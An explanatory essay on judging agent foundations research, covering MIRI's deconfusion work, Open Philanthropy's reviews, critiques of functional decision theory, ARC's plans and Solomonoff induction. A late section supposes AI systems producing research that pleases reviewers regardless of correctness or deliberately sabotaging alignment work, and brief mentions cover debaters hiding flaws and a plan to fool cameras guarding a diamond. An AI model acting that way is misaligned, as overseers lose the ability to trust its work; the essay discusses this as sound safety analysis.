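One of their smaller puzzles had a better outcome. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability *p* that her card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents each time. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she does whatever she would have committed to before seeing the card, so she hides it. Anyone can check the sums.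 The theory's weakness is that it assumes her earlier self could foresee every situation, which Emmy can't do.

### Signs that an outsider could see

If a confusion has been removed, people other than the researcher should be able to tell. They should be able to state formally a question they could previously describe only vaguely. People working separately should reach the same answer, and a familiar mistake should become rare. In an empirical subject, a new prediction should follow. Work on infinity shows the first three of these signs. Work on electromagnetism shows all four, since Maxwell's equations implied waves that Heinrich Hertz produced in a laboratory about twenty years later.

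*Embedded Agency* does best on formal statement. The five-and-ten problem fits into a few lines of code, and even subsystem alignment, the vaguest of the four problems, yields a precise result. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and you can't understand its code. As programs get longer, the number of 1s you would have to see before you could be sure that it will never print 0 grows faster than any computable function. But Demski and Garrabrant call their survey informal, and much of it consists of questions they can't yet state formally.

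Researchers agree much less on answers, as the discussions of the five-and-ten problem show. Some old mistakes have probably become rarer among people who know the survey, who are unlikely to propose just adding a little uncertainty. Soares makes the bolder claim that conversations about AI risk in 1998 went in circles, with serious thinkers saying things that now sound confused, such as "we could just unplug it". That remark makes sense, though it may well be false. It is easy to call a rival view confused, and the label is good evidence only if the people who held the view come to agree.

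Demski and Garrabrant do not try to make predictions about real systems. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while thinking about agency with the wrong basic concepts, not that future AI will cause an accident by reasoning badly about its options. They compare their work to science driven by curiosity and leave it to others to argue that AI needs these particular insights.

According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of forecasting how far the institute would get that year in each research area. Such a forecast can show whether researchers know how fast they are progressing, provided that someone can judge afterwards how far they got. Later in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private, which made that judgment harder for outsiders. Soares compared the unfinished work to Faraday's notebooks, which most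 scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had distilled them. He accepted that MIRI would get less useful criticism as a result of the decision.

### The feeling of understanding

Without outward signs, researchers have to rely on their own sense that a subject has become clearer. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He tested himself by trying to explain what he meant by "optimization". He had to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he concluded that he was still confused. This test is a sensible way to catch confusion, but a person can also give a fluent explanation that is wrong.

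In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how things work better than they do. Their experiments concerned everyday devices, so they don't show that theorists overrate their understanding of agency. But theorists have no ideal agent to take apart, so they can't discover a misunderstanding the way someone can with a lock.

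Other people can sometimes notice a confusion that the researcher can't. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), John Maxwell suggested that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" for two different things. In machine learning the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and usually called for different algorithms.

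The feeling of being confused isn't entirely reliable either. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026) writes that the title phrase has become a sign of membership among researchers in MIRI's tradition, who usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until they have done more mathematics. Such a group has some incentive to keep finding confusion.

In *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, IanWS complains that agent foundations research often leaves its assumptions unstated and works backwards from abstractions, "effectively building a castle in the sky". IanWS compares it to the work of writers such as the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who in IanWS's view start from a metaphor where they need an axiom. IanWS values the subject and wants theorists to list their assumptions so that readers can judge them. A commenter replied that IanWS gives too few examples and faults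 the field both for being too loose and for formalising too much.

The complaint doesn't apply to the five-and-ten problem, where every assumption is in the code. It applies better to the belief that people who resolve such puzzles will be better able to build AI they can trust. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their survey doesn't defend this belief, but a reader who wants to examine its assumptions still has to look for them elsewhere.

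### A year of deconfusion at MIRI

The dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes what this work can be like. From September 2022, Kwa spent a year in a small team that Soares mentored for about four hours a day, one week in every six. The team wanted fundamental insights into how an ideal goal-directed mind would think. It usually studied a problem for a few days to a few months before dropping it as intractable or beside the point. Kwa learned to think more concretely about cognition but was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results, and complained of too few concrete problems and a severe lack of feedback loops. Kwa attributed this to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

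Soares's method was to find two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then work through cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared. Kwa felt able to work through the cases and theorems but never learned how Soares found the intuitions. In one exercise, a driver, Asher, passes a cliff and feels able to swerve off it, but in a deterministic universe Asher could not have swerved. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could", but Asher still has to compare swerving with driving on, even if the laws of physics already determine which will happen. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails at the same kind of comparison.

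Kwa's teammates were more positive. Jeremy Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of life, but agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Gillen had tried to design a very simple agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. Peter Barnett, a teammate, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the team to problems that had motivated MIRI's earlier work, including logical induction. This is modest evidence that those problems are real and not just a matter of MIRI's taste, though it would be stronger if the team hadn't been learning from Soares.

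Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results but felt like "much less of an idiot" about alignment, and could now say how Soares would expect a given proposal to fail. That skill is valuable if Soares is right, but otherwise it only helps predict what Soares will say. Vivek Hebbar, who had brought the team together, pointed out that someone can have good enough intuitions about an informal problem to work on it but be unable to pass them on. Soares says that fields begin to grow quickly once researchers can pass on their intuitions accurately, so work at the stage Hebbar describes has not yet reached that point.

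Soares commented afterwards that he had agreed to the arrangement reluctantly and had warned that he could give it only intermittent attention. He also remembered Kwa asking how to learn these abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares wrote that he would have been doing experiments like that himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment with them. The year was therefore a poor test of what his method can achieve with experienced people and a committed mentor.

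Kwa concluded more broadly that early-stage deconfusion may not deserve much investment, and supported this with an example from the history of biology. In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out from first principles that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but he got no further. James Watson, Francis Crick and Rosalind Franklin discovered the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray data.

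A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that scientists need at least a rough theory to know which data to collect. Neuroscientists have gathered ever more detailed measurements for a century and, in the commenter's view, still understand very little about the brain. Kwa's story also left out Erwin Schrödinger, who argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last but irregular enough to carry information. Watson and Crick both credited him with guiding their search, at a time when many biologists expected the molecule to be a protein. Kwa added a note to the dialogue recommending this reply.

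The full history supports both of them. Biologists learned from Schrödinger's reasoning roughly what kind of molecule to look for, but they needed the X-ray data to identify it. They did so within nine years, whereas it took about two thousand years for someone to turn Archimedes' insights into calculus.

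## Whether other researchers take up the ideas

Watson and Crick had not worked with Schrödinger, but they understood his argument well enough to use it in their own search. Uptake like this is a check on a theorist's feeling of understanding, because it depends on what other people can do with the idea. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of uptake are:

- Attention, which is people reading and discussing an idea. It shows that the idea is interesting or that its author is well known. ARC's ELK contest drew many proposals, but it also offered prize money.
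- Endorsement after review, which is a competent outsider studying the work and judging it good. It shows that this person found no serious mistakes, and that someone besides the authors can see the work's value.
- Use in someone else's work. It shows that people can work with the idea when its inventors aren't there to help, since anyone who has badly misunderstood it will probably get stuck.
- Independent rediscovery, which is people arriving at an idea without having heard of it. It shows that the idea comes from the problem and not from one group's taste. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately defined what it means for a function to be computable. Their definitions look nothing alike, but they pick out exactly the same functions.

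None of this shows that an idea will help make AI safe. Astrologers have endorsed and used one another's methods for two thousand years.

### Twelve reviewers and five results

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose work it found unusually hard to judge. It asked for MIRI's most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction deals with. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about a proof-checking program that can reason about its own proofs.

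Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on ideal-agent theory and, more tentatively, that the theory had less potential to reduce the risks of AI than other research Open Philanthropy could fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent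 graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records mixed opinions. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but thought it less promising than usual as safety research because they didn't expect future AI to reason mainly by proving theorems.

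Two outside reviewers read a paper about learning to predict computations whose results may arrive very late. Both doubted that the paper mattered much, but they disagreed about how hard it was. One thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and pointed out several gaps in MIRI's proof.

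No outside academic in the review saw logical induction either, though it turned out to be MIRI's best-received result. It was on the list, but MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. MIRI staff later added that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper they had written for academic readers.

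### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the reviewers' criticisms. He agreed that neither of MIRI's two finished papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. One gave a method that respects logical relationships between claims, and the other a method that learns from statistical patterns in them. The simple ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

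Soares had also written down his predictions before the reviews began. For the paper on logical relationships, he gave a 60% chance that outsiders would respond with "meh". He was broadly right that outsiders would be lukewarm, but Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got a good outside review, which he had given only a 10% chance. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about delayed computations incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps said that the result's validity "cannot be established", but that the gaps could probably be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author posted clarifications.

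MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky gave a reason in an email that Open Philanthropy saw beforehand. He expected techniques usable in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have invented. He thought a proof that looks hard usually means that researchers are still "flailing around". If he is right, reviewers can't distinguish a brilliant simple idea from a dull one. Soares hoped that a track record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually make MIRI's intuitions easier to judge.

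### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more money, $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). It did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety whom at least one of its close advisers, and the field generally, considered outstanding. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

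MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) told supporters, correctly, that Open Philanthropy now thought better of MIRI's technical output. But most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The review mainly made it more confident that MIRI's research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy (2019) added another $2.65 million over two years.

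If a funder consults enough people, one of them will probably be enthusiastic, so a single glowing review is normally weak evidence. This one is stronger evidence because it concerned a result that the outside academics had not been able to read in 2016. But the grant is little evidence of how many experts were convinced, because a funder can sensibly pay for research that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough.

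### Dewey's argument from few advocates

In 2017, Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, counted this reception against ideal-agent theory. If the theory were very promising, Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to champion it, especially thoughtful ones who already cared about the risks. Good basic science usually wins over some outsiders even if they find its style strange, and anything that applied to current AI systems ought to interest the people who build them. Dewey therefore became less confident both that the theory was good basic science and that it would apply to systems like today's.

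Dewey thought that MIRI's position outside universities and its unfamiliar style of writing explained some of the lack of interest in its work, but not most of it. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised one of them. He would have expected more careless and dismissive reviews if they had been reacting to MIRI's position or style.

Other ideas that MIRI promoted had also caught on. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were working on how to specify human values and on corrigibility (building AI that accepts correction). Stuart Russell, the centre's founder, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI's manner had not stopped those ideas from spreading, so it probably wasn't the main obstacle to ideal-agent theory either.

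This comparison is the best part of Dewey's argument, but it is an imperfect test. Specifying values is closer to what machine learning researchers already do, so it would probably spread more easily even if ideal-agent theory were just as important. Dewey also admitted not knowing how many strong advocates it would take to change the conclusion.

Dewey made one exception, for MIRI's work on decision theory, which asks what makes a choice rational. That work had also won over few professional philosophers, but Dewey was "pretty sure" it was a very significant step forward. Dewey based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously, and partly on the lack of good objections to it. In this case, Dewey blamed the lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication. No similar group of outsiders had vouched for the rest of ideal-agent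 theory.

### Philosophers and functional decision theory

The theory Dewey had in mind is easiest to see when an agent faces its own copy. Suppose the police arrest you and your exact twin and question you separately. You each serve one year if you both stay silent and five if you both confess. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten.

Under causal decision theory, one of the two leading accounts among philosophers, you consider only what your action will cause. Confessing saves you a year if your twin stays silent and five years if your twin confesses, so you confess. Your twin reasons the same way, so you both serve five years. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed asking instead which output of your decision procedure would be best. Your twin runs the same procedure, so if it outputs silence, you both serve only one year.

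Yudkowsky and Soares submitted a paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he had recommended another round of major revisions, but the paper had already been through one and the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but was not clear or accurate enough, and he denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

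Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you will never face blackmail again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because blackmailers would probably leave you alone if they could predict that you would refuse. Schwarz found this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and would lose everything to save $1, but acknowledged that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

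William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gave a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100, and the left box is free but may contain a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that you would go right and that the bomb is therefore on the left. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box, because if your decision procedure outputs "left", the simulation's should have too, and there would be no bomb.

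The theory's defenders judge a decision rule by its results for everyone who might face the choice. People who always go right lose $100. Of those who always go left, about one in a trillion trillion burns and the rest lose nothing. MacAskill replied that if you know for certain what each box contains, you should take the better one.

A MIRI employee objected to MacAskill's principle with a bet on a fair coin. A reliable predictor pays you $2 if you win and asks for $1 if you lose, but it pays only people who would honour their losses. Once you have lost, you are certain to be better off not paying. Someone who follows the principle would therefore refuse to pay and so never collects a win, while someone who would pay gains 50 cents per toss on average.

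Schwarz and MacAskill also raised a technical objection that does not depend on intuitions about bombs. A decision procedure's output in a given situation is a mathematical fact. To compare options, the theory needs an account of what would follow if that fact were different, which is like asking what the world would be like if 7 were even. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of this. MacAskill concluded that without one, they had offered "a promissory note" instead of a new decision theory. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because it lacks a similar account.

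The theory eventually reached *The Journal of Philosophy*, where *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it as a solution to counterexamples that trouble both leading theories. Publication won few converts. Ben Levinstein's page at the University of Illinois describes him as a proponent "on some days". A critic's informal count in the blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* originally included him as the theory's only academic adherent, but was later revised to zero.

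Other researchers have used the theory more than they have endorsed it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) applies it to evolution. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates it in diagrams that show what depends on what, including the agent's decision rule, and finds that the theory would need something like a formal account of logical causes. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) addresses the problem of reasoning from impossible suppositions. People other than its inventors can evidently work with the theory, but they get stuck on the part that Yudkowsky and Soares marked as unfinished.

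The theory may be a rediscovery. Schwarz noticed that it closely resembles earlier proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and complained that the paper mentioned neither. If Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know of that work, cases like the twins and the blackmailer probably lead people to this kind of answer. The answer could still be wrong, since people can independently make the same mistake.

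Dewey's exception looks weaker than it did in 2017. Dewey relied partly on the absence of good objections, and two careful critics, Schwarz and MacAskill, have since published several. Poor communication played a part, as Schwarz's report confirms, but both critics understood the theory well enough to explain it clearly and still rejected it.

Academic philosophers' rejection of LessWrong-style decision theory may matter less for AI than for philosophy. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Christiano's view that much of the academics' lack of interest comes from a disagreement about what decision theory is for. Philosophers usually want to know which act is rational for someone already in a situation, whereas someone building an AI wants to know which way of deciding will serve it best over its lifetime. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish agents might do better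 on that measure with functional decision theory, but would rather build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, for example, if each cared about the other's sentence as much as her own, she would add their years together. Confessing would lead to ten years in total whatever the other did, and staying silent would lead to two or ten, so she would have no reason to confess.

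### Whether a newcomer can restate the plan

An idea can't spread far if people who want to understand it can't. David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after arriving, he volunteered to write public accounts of its plans. ARC supported the project, but he kept postponing it because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. He published an account in 2025, after leaving ARC. By then he was very sceptical that the plan would work, and he warned that his account probably still misrepresented Christiano and Xu.

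The difficulty probably lay in the plan or in how people explained it, rather than in the person trying to learn it. Another ARC researcher commented that Matolcsi's posts did a good job of describing the plan, the usual objections and ARC's usual replies. The same researcher thought the best case for the work was an intermediate goal rather than the plan's particular uses. That goal was a formal way of explaining neural networks, which would probably turn out to be useful for something. ARC's members therefore differed somewhat about why their work was worth doing.

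A reply from ARC in 2026 suggests a simpler explanation. Matolcsi had tried to set out how ARC would decide which parts of a network's behaviour needed explaining, but ARC wrote that it "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". It had since changed its approach and considered its new answers less ambiguous and easier to prove wrong. So Matolcsi had been trying to restate ideas that were still partly unsettled, which would have been difficult however well Christiano and Xu explained them.

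The episode is evidence that the plan was immature, but not that it was wrong. Faraday's notebooks would have been hard to restate too. But if only two people can say what a plan is, others can't be sure whether they have found a flaw in it or misunderstood it. Matolcsi expressed this doubt about each problem in the posts.

### How uptake misleads

Agreement among researchers is much weaker evidence that an idea is good when they share assumptions. Suppose each reviewer endorses 80% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that an idea is good, and five independent endorsements multiply them by 32. But if four of the five reviewers trust the judgment of the first, all five endorsements together only double the odds. Researchers in a small field who read the same forum and learn from the same few mentors are somewhere between these extremes.

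Outsiders often can't tell whether a researcher is optimistic about an idea because they understand the problem well or because they share the assumptions behind it. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work and had thought about the relevant topics for longest. It suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. But he had also worked with MIRI, so he might have come to share more of its assumptions.

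Researchers also tend to choose problems they can make progress on. In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published a post-mortem of the field arguing that this tendency had drawn most of the field away from the problems that matter. In one of his examples, Alice spends a few months on ELK and Bob spends the same time on debate. Alice learns why ELK is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for work on governance. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays.

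As a hypothetical example, if 100 people try each of two problems, and 10% stay with the first but 60% stay with the second, the second soon has six times as many researchers. A newcomer might wrongly conclude that researchers had judged the second problem more important.

One reply called the example "massively overconfident". ELK and debate face strong theoretical objections, but nobody has proved either approach hopeless. The reply compared them with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. No known fast method solves every case, but there are fast methods for some restricted kinds. If researchers had given up on debate because of the objections, they would never have run the experiments in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The reply counted those experiments as genuine progress, while Wentworth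 would presumably class them with Bob's toy results.

The reply is right about Alice. Wentworth stipulates that she is correct to give up, but she would feel just as stuck if a solution were one idea away. Wentworth is still right about numbers, because debate's popularity isn't evidence that it will work. Researchers' findings after taking it up are better evidence. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could hide flaws in their arguments, and later theorists proved that different rules could prevent this under certain conditions.

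Theorists can drift in the same way. More of them will keep working on a puzzle that yields a neat theorem than on a vague question about how to make an AI trustworthy, even if the vague question matters more.

### Judging the research or the process behind it

Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone judging a string theory textbook written by professors could check the physics, or could ask who the professors are and how they wrote it. Most real evaluations do both. Open Philanthropy, for example, commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers, but it also gave weight to how long MIRI's staff had thought about AI risk and how seriously they took it.

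Carlsmith argues that outputs are easiest to judge when success means raising a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a fairly good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is hardest, because reviewers can do little to check it except think about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. They therefore rely more on how the work was produced. When a colleague presents an argument about ideal agents, her readers can usually assume that she is trying to get it right and isn't just writing whatever they will approve of.

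That assumption becomes less safe when an AI writes the argument. Developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, so a system may learn to produce work that reviewers like whether or not it is correct. Carlsmith worries about this even for systems with no hidden aims. An AI that wanted to sabotage the research would be a further problem.

The amount of AI-generated work would also strain human review. Dewey spent about 100 hours on one research agenda and was still unsure about it. Reviewing a thousand agendas of that size as carefully would take 100,000 hours, or 50 people working full time for a year. Agreement among the AI systems would not be a good substitute for this review. A thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, so their agreement would be much less independent than that of Church and Turing, who separately reached equivalent definitions of computability.

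Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to test and improve ways of evaluating everything else. One such test would be to plant known flaws in otherwise sound theoretical arguments and count how many of them human or AI reviewers catch. This would give at least a rough measure of how good reviewers are at finding flaws, which worst-case research has never had. But reviewers who catch every planted flaw may still miss flaws too subtle for anyone to have thought of planting.

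## The charge that ideal-agent theory has no feedback loops

The engineer in the bridge example calculated how far her deck would sag, then parked trucks on it and measured. Critics of ideal-agent theory complain that its researchers only do the calculation. In 2025 Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explained why experiments seemed irrelevant to this kind of work, and an anonymous critic replied with a comment longer than the essay. The complaint, which Kwa also made after a year at MIRI, comes to this:

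- Researchers go astray when nothing outside their own judgment corrects them.
- Checking a proof can expose a mistake in the deduction, but not a bad choice of definition or problem.
- Nobody has used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system.
- Researchers could therefore work in the wrong direction for years without noticing.

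### Years without an experiment

Small errors of judgment add up quickly. Suppose a theory depends on ten choices, such as what to count as an agent, and a researcher has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. If an outside check catches nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them, the chance rises to about 90%.

The critic thinks that people who attempt difficult science without feedback loops almost always fail. The commenter aysja replied with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic answered that the physical theories on the list succeeded because scientists later compared them with observations.

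Einstein is the hardest case for the critic. A commenter on *My research agenda in agent foundations* pointed out that Einstein suspected at 16 that something was strange about light, did very little experimenting, and took about ten years to produce a theory. But he was trying to reconcile Maxwell's equations with the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Physicists had already tested both extensively, so earlier experiments ruled out most theories he might have proposed.

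Altair claims a similar advantage. After decades of living among people and talking to other researchers, Altair expects to need no more data about agents, only a better understanding of what we already know. The critic pointed out that we still don't know how far the AI systems we want to align can be described as agents. Even people fit that description in some ways and not in others. Nobody can learn how well a trained network fits it by living among people, so Altair has much looser constraints than Einstein had.

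### What a proof can correct

Proofs sometimes correct more than the deduction, as a theorem about Solomonoff's predictor shows. The predictor averages the predictions of every computer program that fits the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Ideally, it would learn any pattern that a computer can generate, and would itself run on a computer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's proof that no predictor can do both:

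1. Take any predictor that runs on a computer and gives probabilities for the next bit, 0 or 1.
2. Build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit that it considers no more than 50% likely.
3. A computer can generate this sequence, because it can run the predictor.
4. The predictor never gives the correct bit more than 50%, so it never learns the pattern.

Later theorists tried to avoid this result by weakening the requirement that a computer can run the predictor, but Sterkenburg shows that a more general version of the proof also rules out their weaker versions. Theorists therefore learned, without running an experiment, that they had to give up the aim of having both properties. But a proof can only rule out aims that contradict each other, and many consistent definitions of an ideal agent could still be useless to people building AI.

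### Dewey's missing precedents

In 2017 Dewey looked for cases in which someone had used a complete mathematical description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, and found none. His main test cases were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, which extends it to choose actions with the highest expected reward. Both are closely related to MIRI's work, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought that was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

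Dewey also worried that engineers could use an ideal description only by approximating it, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He admitted he had no evidence about this. He thought the lack of precedents most likely meant that the approach was unpromising, but that perhaps too few people had tried it. He said more attempts would be the most likely thing to make him more optimistic.

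Partly for these reasons and partly because the theory had few advocates, Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature work would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to use. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to provide that help, and he had more hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This drop reflects his optimism about a rival approach and isn't further evidence that the theory is wrong. He still wanted funders to support enough of the work to find out whether he had underrated it.

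### Solomonoff's predictor and trained networks

Researchers have since made some of the attempts Dewey wanted to see. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses Solomonoff's theory to explain how networks learn from the text or data in their input. In it, a group from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University reviews its own work.

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different hidden bias. To predict well, it has to estimate the bias from the tosses so far. If all biases are equally common in training and the network sees seven heads in ten tosses, the best possible prediction is a 67% chance of heads on the next toss. If the training data instead came from every possible program, with shorter programs more common, the best possible predictor would be Solomonoff's. The group found that trained networks can match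 the ideal predictor exactly on some simple kinds of data.

The match can fail on unfamiliar data. In one test, the group trained networks on sequences of 256 steps and then gave them sequences of 1,024. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, failed badly, while an older kind got worse only gradually. The ideal predictor still predicted the longer sequences well. Solomonoff's theory doesn't guarantee how a network will behave outside its training data, which is what people worried about alignment most need to know.

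Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied Dewey's worry about approximations directly. Let *w* be the weight of some environment in the training mixture, and let η be how much worse the trained predictor is than the ideal one, measured in bits of prediction loss over the whole mixture. Leaving out constant factors, the total prediction errors in that environment are at most

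- log₂(1/*w*) for the ideal predictor
- log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w* for the trained one

If η is 0.01 and the environment has a weight of one in a million, the ideal predictor's limit is about 20 and the trained predictor's is about 10,020. Averaged over all environments, the extra error is about 0.01. The trained predictor can guess at random for thousands of steps in a rare environment, because that environment hardly affects its average score. Li and Teng proved that some predictors perform this badly, though a particular trained network may do much better.

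Dewey's worry was therefore partly right. An approximation keeps the ideal predictor's advantage on average but can lose it in rare situations, such as a plan to fool the cameras guarding a diamond. Li and Teng's results also support adding training data from rare but important tasks as a remedy. Raising the weight in the example to one in a thousand lowers the extra error from 10,000 to 10.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, used the theory to design a method for choosing the few worked examples a language model is given for a task. They chose examples on which the model had been least confident. On several text classification tests, this worked better than choosing those on which it had been most confident, especially for smaller models. But machine learning researchers have long known that hard examples can be the most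 informative, so Wan and Mei might have found the same method without Solomonoff induction.

Theorists have also explained how an AI agent can go wrong by treating its own choices as evidence. Suppose a model learns to imitate an expert who always opens the door with a prize behind it, because she can see a secret mark. The model can't see the mark, so it opens a door at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize. In theory, an agent can avoid this error by learning only from the results of its actions, and not from the fact that it chose them. Nobody had tested the general version of this solution when the DeepMind group wrote its review.

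Researchers have therefore now used ideal descriptions to explain or predict what real systems do, but nobody in these cases used one to make an AI system safer. Most of the cases also concern Solomonoff's theory, which MIRI wanted to go beyond because the theory's predictor is outside the world it predicts.

### Shannon, Turing and Bayes

Soares replied to Dewey that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as penalties for complexity. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. Bayes's theory of probability, for example, helps machine learning researchers justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly.

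He also gave an example of the kind of mistake he hoped theory would prevent. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That small decision was still causing security holes decades later.

Like his examples of deconfusion, Soares's precedents are all successes. The critic of Altair's essay complained that people hear only about the elegant mathematics that later turns out to be useful. One failure is Lord Kelvin's 1867 proposal that atoms were knotted rings swirling in the ether, a substance that physicists thought filled all space. His colleague Peter Guthrie Tait began cataloguing the possible knots. The ether doesn't exist and atoms aren't knots, but the catalogue helped found a branch of mathematics. Tait could have checked every knot correctly without learning that atoms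 aren't made of them.

Soares gave no count of the attempts, so we can't tell whether three successes is an excellent record, as it would be in six attempts, or a poor one, as it would be in six hundred. As aysja pointed out, most experiments lead nowhere too, and a few great successes can make up for many failures. That is a good reason to fund some basic theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular theory is more like Turing's or Kelvin's.

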